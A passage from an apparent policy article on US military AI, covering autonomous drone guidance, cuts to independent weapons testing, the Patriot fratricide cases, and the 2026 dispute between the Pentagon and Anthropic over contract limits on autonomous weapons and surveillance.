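Luckey has been more consistent. He has long argued that landmines already work without a person in control and can't tell a school bus from a tank, while a smarter weapon could at least try. He's right about landmines, but they stay where they're buried, while a swarm can go looking for targets, so its mistakes can spread much further.

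### Speed against safeguards

The strongest evidence for moving quickly comes from Ukraine. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Software that can follow the target for the last few hundred meters solves much of the problem. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. By that estimate, an army without the software would need at least three times as many drones to do the same damage.

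Supporters of speed also point to rivals. Trump wrote in his June memorandum that America's competitors were deploying AI and autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is true, an American base may have to defend itself against machines that attack without human approval. This is a good argument for automating the defense of the base, which the 2023 directive already treats leniently, but a weaker one for letting drones find and attack targets on their own. Hegseth has moved to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

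The Brennan Center, a liberal-leaning law and policy institute at New York University, makes the opposing case in its report on the business of military AI. It says the Pentagon has cut back testing and its work on preventing civilian harm while relying more on AI companies. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees realistic weapons testing to shrink from more than 90 staff to 46. The Pentagon had also moved that year to close its offices for reducing civilian harm. Hegseth said the testing office had been doing redundant work, and the services still run their own tests. But an independent office is most useful when a service or company badly wants its weapon to pass.

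Even a mature weapon like the Patriot missile system can go wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. Having people in a position to stop the launches was not enough to prevent them.

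Part of this disagreement comes from confusing how quickly a weapon must react in battle with how quickly the Pentagon should test it. A weapon sometimes has to react in less than a second, but that doesn't determine whether testing should take two weeks or two years. A month of careful tests can lead troops to use a weapon sooner in battle, because they won't hesitate to switch it on if they trust it.

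The 2023 directive requires new tests after a change to an autonomous weapon's software, to make sure its safety features still work, but Hegseth wants new AI models in service within 30 days. Both are possible if computers can run most of the tests in simulation, which would be a good use for Ender's Foundry. If the tests require field trials in a desert with drones and a few hundred soldiers, the Pentagon will probably have to relax either the testing requirement or the 30-day deadline. The co-directors could usefully work out what it would take to keep both.

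### Suppliers who set their own limits

In January Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. This language prevents a supplier from forbidding uses that the law allows. The AI company Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was already using on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

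Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though he didn't claim that such weapons would always be wrong. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models' reliability. Officials replied that they had no plans to use AI in such weapons, and that a company shouldn't get a veto over lawful military operations. Michael led the talks for the Pentagon.

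The talks collapsed on 27 February 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. Anthropic sued. In a preliminary ruling in March, a federal judge in California blocked the measures as probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April the D.C. Circuit let a related designation stand while it considered a separate challenge.

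Trump made the Pentagon's position government policy in June. In the same memorandum that called for a new directive, he ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policies, with exceptions of up to a year. He also wanted to stop any company from disabling or altering an AI system that troops depend on. That is reasonable, because a general can't have a supplier switching off his software during a battle. But preventing a company from interfering during an operation is different from forbidding it to decline a job in advance.

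Unlike Anthropic, xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. OpenAI reached its own agreement hours after the talks with Anthropic failed. It accepted lawful use in general but said its models would not direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because that limit depends partly on Pentagon policy, the wording of Directive 3000.09 matters even to companies that never build a weapon. OpenAI has said its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed, so a looser directive shouldn't weaken the limit, but outsiders can't confirm this without the full contract.

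Musk has an interest in this dispute too. If the study recommends buying only AI models that come without restrictions, SpaceX, which owns xAI, will have fewer competitors. Hegseth and Trump have already ordered much the same thing, though.

### What to look for in the public report

Almost any report on AI weapons will endorse human control, but the study would be more useful if it specified which decisions a person has to make and how much time they need to make them. Suppose one operator supervises a drone swarm that proposes ten targets a minute. She has six seconds for each, which is enough to press a button but probably not to notice that a truck has a red cross on its roof. The co-directors could recommend limiting how many targets one person approves, or allowing the swarm to attack only certain things, such as radars that are transmitting.

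The report's treatment of testing will be easier to judge, because testing costs money. If the co-directors recommend thousands of autonomous drones, they should say who will test them, against what kinds of jamming and deception, and what happens after each software update. Hegseth cut the independent testing office, so a recommendation to rebuild it would be surprising and a good sign that the panel was willing to disagree with him. It would be worrying if the report left all testing to the manufacturer, however advanced the weapon.

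The study should also check whether a weapon could keep working if the Pentagon had to replace its AI model. Hegseth's strategy and Trump's memorandum both favor using several suppliers, and Hegseth told program managers to buy systems with parts that another company can replace without the original contractor's help. The report could propose a practical test, such as removing one company's model during an exercise and timing how long it takes to get the drones flying with another's. Relying on one supplier is dangerous even if that supplier is loyal and its model is excellent, because an enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools one drone can fool them all.
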